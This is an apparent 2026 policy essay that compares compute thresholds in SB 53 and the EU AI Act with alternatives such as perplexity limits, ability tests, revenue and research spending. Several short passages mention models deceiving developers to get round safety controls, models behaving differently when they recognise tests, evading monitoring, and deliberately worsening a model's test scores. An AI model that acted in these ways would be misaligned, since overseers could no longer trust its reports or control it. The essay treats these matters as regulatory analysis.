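Anthropic had made a similar statement in early 2025, when it told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Mollick's note on his blog. At the earlier price of $160 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, $20 million to $40 million buys 1.3 to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold and well below California's. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, but a model three times the size could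 still have stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP.

McCandlish's "most" leaves room for a few models above the threshold, and one would be enough to make a company of Anthropic's size a large frontier developer under SB 53. But some of the law's duties apply to each model separately. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains that a developer must publish a report before offering a new frontier model to others, and that a large developer must include its assessments of catastrophic risk. Anthropic would not have to publish that report for a model below 10²⁶ operations, or show an official how it had calculated the total.

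According to IT之家, McCandlish also claimed that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face hack outside the rules. His basis for this is unclear, because the agents were OpenAI's and he conceded that Anthropic does not know how much compute other developers use. The definition of an incident may have mattered more than the compute threshold. According to the summary of SB 53 in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a loss of control is a critical incident if it results in death or injury. A hack that injured nobody might therefore not be reportable, however much compute went into the model, unless it met another part of the definition, such as the model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls.

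### Anthropic's proposal of 10²⁵

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in September 2025, it also asked for the compute threshold to be widened later, according to La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models from large developers. That month, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed two policy frameworks that Anthropic had just published and found their obligations for developers unambitious, in *AI #173* of his newsletter, thezvi.

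A tenfold reduction offsets about 25 months of algorithmic progress if efficiency triples each year, and 15 months if it rises sixfold. The 10²⁶ threshold dates from October 2023, more than three years before McCandlish's post. At the slower rate, a threshold that kept covering the same abilities would have fallen to about 3 × 10²⁴ by the time of the post. Anthropic's number is therefore too high to cover those abilities, though much closer than the current one.

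Erben and colleagues instead want the EU to raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. This conflicts less with Anthropic's proposal than it seems to, because the EU's threshold applies to developers of any size, so a low one burdens small firms, whereas Anthropic would lower the threshold only for large developers. But if a revenue test like California's decided which developers are large, Anthropic's proposal would miss new companies with a great deal of investment and few sales. One that had raised $2 billion and trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have no duties.

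McCandlish expects the lower number to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. The proposal deserves some credit because it would add to Anthropic's own duties, but the efficiency claim is also good publicity, and nobody outside the company can check it.

### Perplexity as a common measure

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had proposed comparing models by a measure that reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommends perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts held-out text, meaning text that developers have kept out of its training data. For a text of n tokens,

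log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the loss that scaling laws predict. Perplexity itself is e raised to that power. A model that gave the correct token a probability of one half the first time and one eighth the second has a log-perplexity of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, so it was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

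OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5 on a held-out part of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model with a score of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, where this probability would be about 50%, but does not know which abilities.

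He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date. Such a limit would stop development at an agreed point, whereas the compute thresholds in law only decide who has extra duties. A law could also use perplexity to decide who has those duties.

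Perplexity has an advantage over an operation count. If a better design halves the compute needed for a given loss, the count halves but the perplexity stays the same. Nobody has to decide whether a 4-bit operation counts in full or whether a multiplication by zero counts at all. Thezvi quotes an employee of METR, a research group that tests AI models, who was writing in a personal capacity and prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

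### Reasoning models with unchanged scores

Pachocki concedes that perplexity misses progress after pre-training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the other lead author of the 2020 study, showed how much it misses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and discussed the drawbacks of loss as the basis for a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with ability measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests:

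| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their ability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Kaplan also fears that limiting only pre-training would push developers towards reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models learn unintended behaviour. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of environments for such training and has some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Including post-training operations in the count would show a shift towards reinforcement learning, though it would not measure the risk.

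### Tokenizers, test text and deliberate mistakes

Scores from different developers are not directly comparable, because a score per token depends on how the software splits text into tokens. Llama 3's new vocabulary, for example, made the average English token 24% longer. If a model predicts each character equally well with either vocabulary, a log-perplexity of 0.80 with the shorter tokens would become 0.99 with the longer ones. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between the scores of GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's 2026 models.

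Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, instead of the number of tokens, corrects this and gives about 0.36 bits per byte in both cases. According to thezvi, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this unit for comparisons between developers. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, but that comparison worked only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test text.

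Choosing the text is harder, because a model trained on a lot of code will predict OpenAI's code better than an equally able model trained mostly on books. Pachocki acknowledges the problem and calls code a poor indicator of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The test set is also small, according to thezvi, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. An independent body could hold a larger, more varied test set, as long as it kept the text secret.

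A perplexity limit also gives developers a reason to make their models score badly on the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. If 1% of the test tokens contain the letter and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a million, this alone raises a log-perplexity of 0.76 to about 0.89, which is between the values for GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. An auditor who examined the loss token by token would catch this, but might miss subtler changes to the training text. Larsen and colleagues still consider a perplexity limit useful, though less so than other ways of slowing development.

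Developers can forecast perplexity from smaller runs, but not precisely enough to be sure which side of a nearby limit a model will fall on. By the scaling law used earlier for number formats, going from 0.70 to 0.68 takes only 1.8 times as much compute, or somewhat more if models are approaching the lowest loss that the text allows. Nobody knows what that minimum is, so a legislator could not tell how much ability a further drop of 0.01 represents.

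### Tests of ability

Kaplan would track perplexity alongside tests of the finished model's abilities, including its ability to evade monitoring. Such tests directly measure abilities that the other numbers only approximate, and they reflect any changes the developer made after pre-training. They come too late to decide how well a company must protect a model during training, although a developer can test partly trained copies.

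METR's best-known test estimates how long a programming task a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not establish an upper bound. If a law had set a threshold of ten hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model exceeded it. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, whereas the two ways of estimating training compute differ by an average factor of 1.4.

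New tasks would narrow the interval, but only until the next models solved them too. Statistical methods that link old and new benchmarks, such as the one Ho and colleagues developed in 2025, could keep a legal threshold on one scale as the tests changed. But Lee also notes that METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to mark, unlike much human work. Linking more tests of the same kind would not correct that.

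A model's ability is easier to check than a training compute total that exists only in the developer's records, because outsiders with access to the model can repeat a test. But a developer that wanted a low score could supply poor tools or allow too little time for reasoning. The model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, and Pachocki expects models to recognise tests more often. A legal test would have to fix the tools and the reasoning budget, and the examiners would need to run it themselves.

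Kaplan also suggests tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, and McCandlish wants regulators to consider it. This would help detect the danger that worries both companies most, but outsiders cannot yet verify the speedup. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a review of Anthropic's internal data in which METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's many redactions make the work harder to check.

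### Revenue, research spending and users

Other measures describe the company or its customers and leave the model aside.

| Measure | Developer knows it before training | Outsiders can check it | An easy way to game it | Effect of new techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | yes | partly, from chip records | leave out activities | better algorithms weaken the link with ability |
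| Perplexity | only as a forecast | with the base model and a common text | make the model worse on some tokens | misses progress after pre-training |
| Tests of ability | no | with access to the model | weak tools, little reasoning time | tests become too easy |
| Company revenue | yes, for the previous year | yes, where accounts are audited | train in a separate company | none |
| Research spending | roughly, from the budget | partly, from accounts | record research as customer service | cheaper computing buys more research |
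| Number of users | no | partly | sell through other companies | none |

SB 53's revenue threshold counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which blocks the simplest way to avoid it, splitting revenue among them. The threshold also lags because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company with revenue of $100 million in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026 would not become a large developer until 2027. Revenue works well for deciding who can afford a duty, but it needs to be paired with a measure that separates AI laboratories from other large companies, such as supermarket chains.

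A threshold on a company's total research spending could usefully supplement the operation count. A company that trains more efficiently has usually paid for experiments to learn how, and these can cost far more than the final training runs. The threshold would include those experiments without having to divide them among models. If Anthropic's recent progress owes as much to algorithms as McCandlish says, a spending threshold would still cover the company even when a threshold on single training runs missed its models. The weakness is that the same chips serve customers and run experiments, and the developer decides how to record their cost.

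The number of users measures how far a model's faults could spread, and the AI Act already treats a large number of business users as a sign of market impact. But this measure fails almost completely for the most advanced models. Anthropic's charts accompanying Kaplan's article include three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released and that therefore had no public users. 机器之心 notes that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's strongest released model. It is also impossible to count the users of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

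### Compute first, tests second

Developers once used compute to schedule their own tests. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary, compares OpenAI's plan to test at every doubling of compute with Anthropic's commitment to test at every fourfold increase. Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, OpenAI's rule would require three new rounds of tests and Anthropic's only one.

Both rules depend on the assumption that a more capable model takes more compute. A rule based only on training compute would probably have required no new tests for GPT-5, and a first filter based on compute has the same weakness. To reduce this weakness, a developer could test at every doubling of compute or every three months, whichever comes first, and after any substantial round of post-training.

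Kaplan proposes embedding outside auditors in AI companies and making the companies wait before using a new model internally to develop its successor. The wait would start when training ended, which an auditor could observe without calculating the total number of operations. The proposal would still need a rule to distinguish frontier models from the many small models that a large laboratory trains, and that rule could use an operation count.

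### Operations as one trigger among several

One argument for keeping operations in the law is that, of the measures in the table, only training operations are both specific to a model and known to the developer before training, when security decisions have to be made. An operation threshold also covers a new company with no revenue or users. A company that trains its first model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP has spent about $320 million at the earlier price, and officials should know about the company before it sells anything. McCandlish still calls compute an essential foundation of AI research, and his company wants to keep the operation count but lower the threshold.

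A low threshold needs constant adjustment, and a high one mostly covers developers who train inefficiently. If two companies train equally capable models, one with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the other with 1.5 × 10²⁶, only the less efficient company must report its model in California. A threshold in a statute may also lead officials to treat every model below it as safe. Adding more triggers reduces that danger, but each creates its own disputes and covers some harmless models, and a small developer would have to pay for advice on every trigger.

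The objections to counting operations are much weaker if exceeding any one of several thresholds is enough to bring a model under the rules, as Casper and colleagues recommend for cost and operations. A legislature could require companies above a revenue or research-spending limit to test all their general models except those below a low compute floor, and keep the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for everyone else. A twofold counting error near the floor would then matter little, as long as the floor was far below the compute used for the models that cause concern. The floor would still have to fall as algorithms improved.
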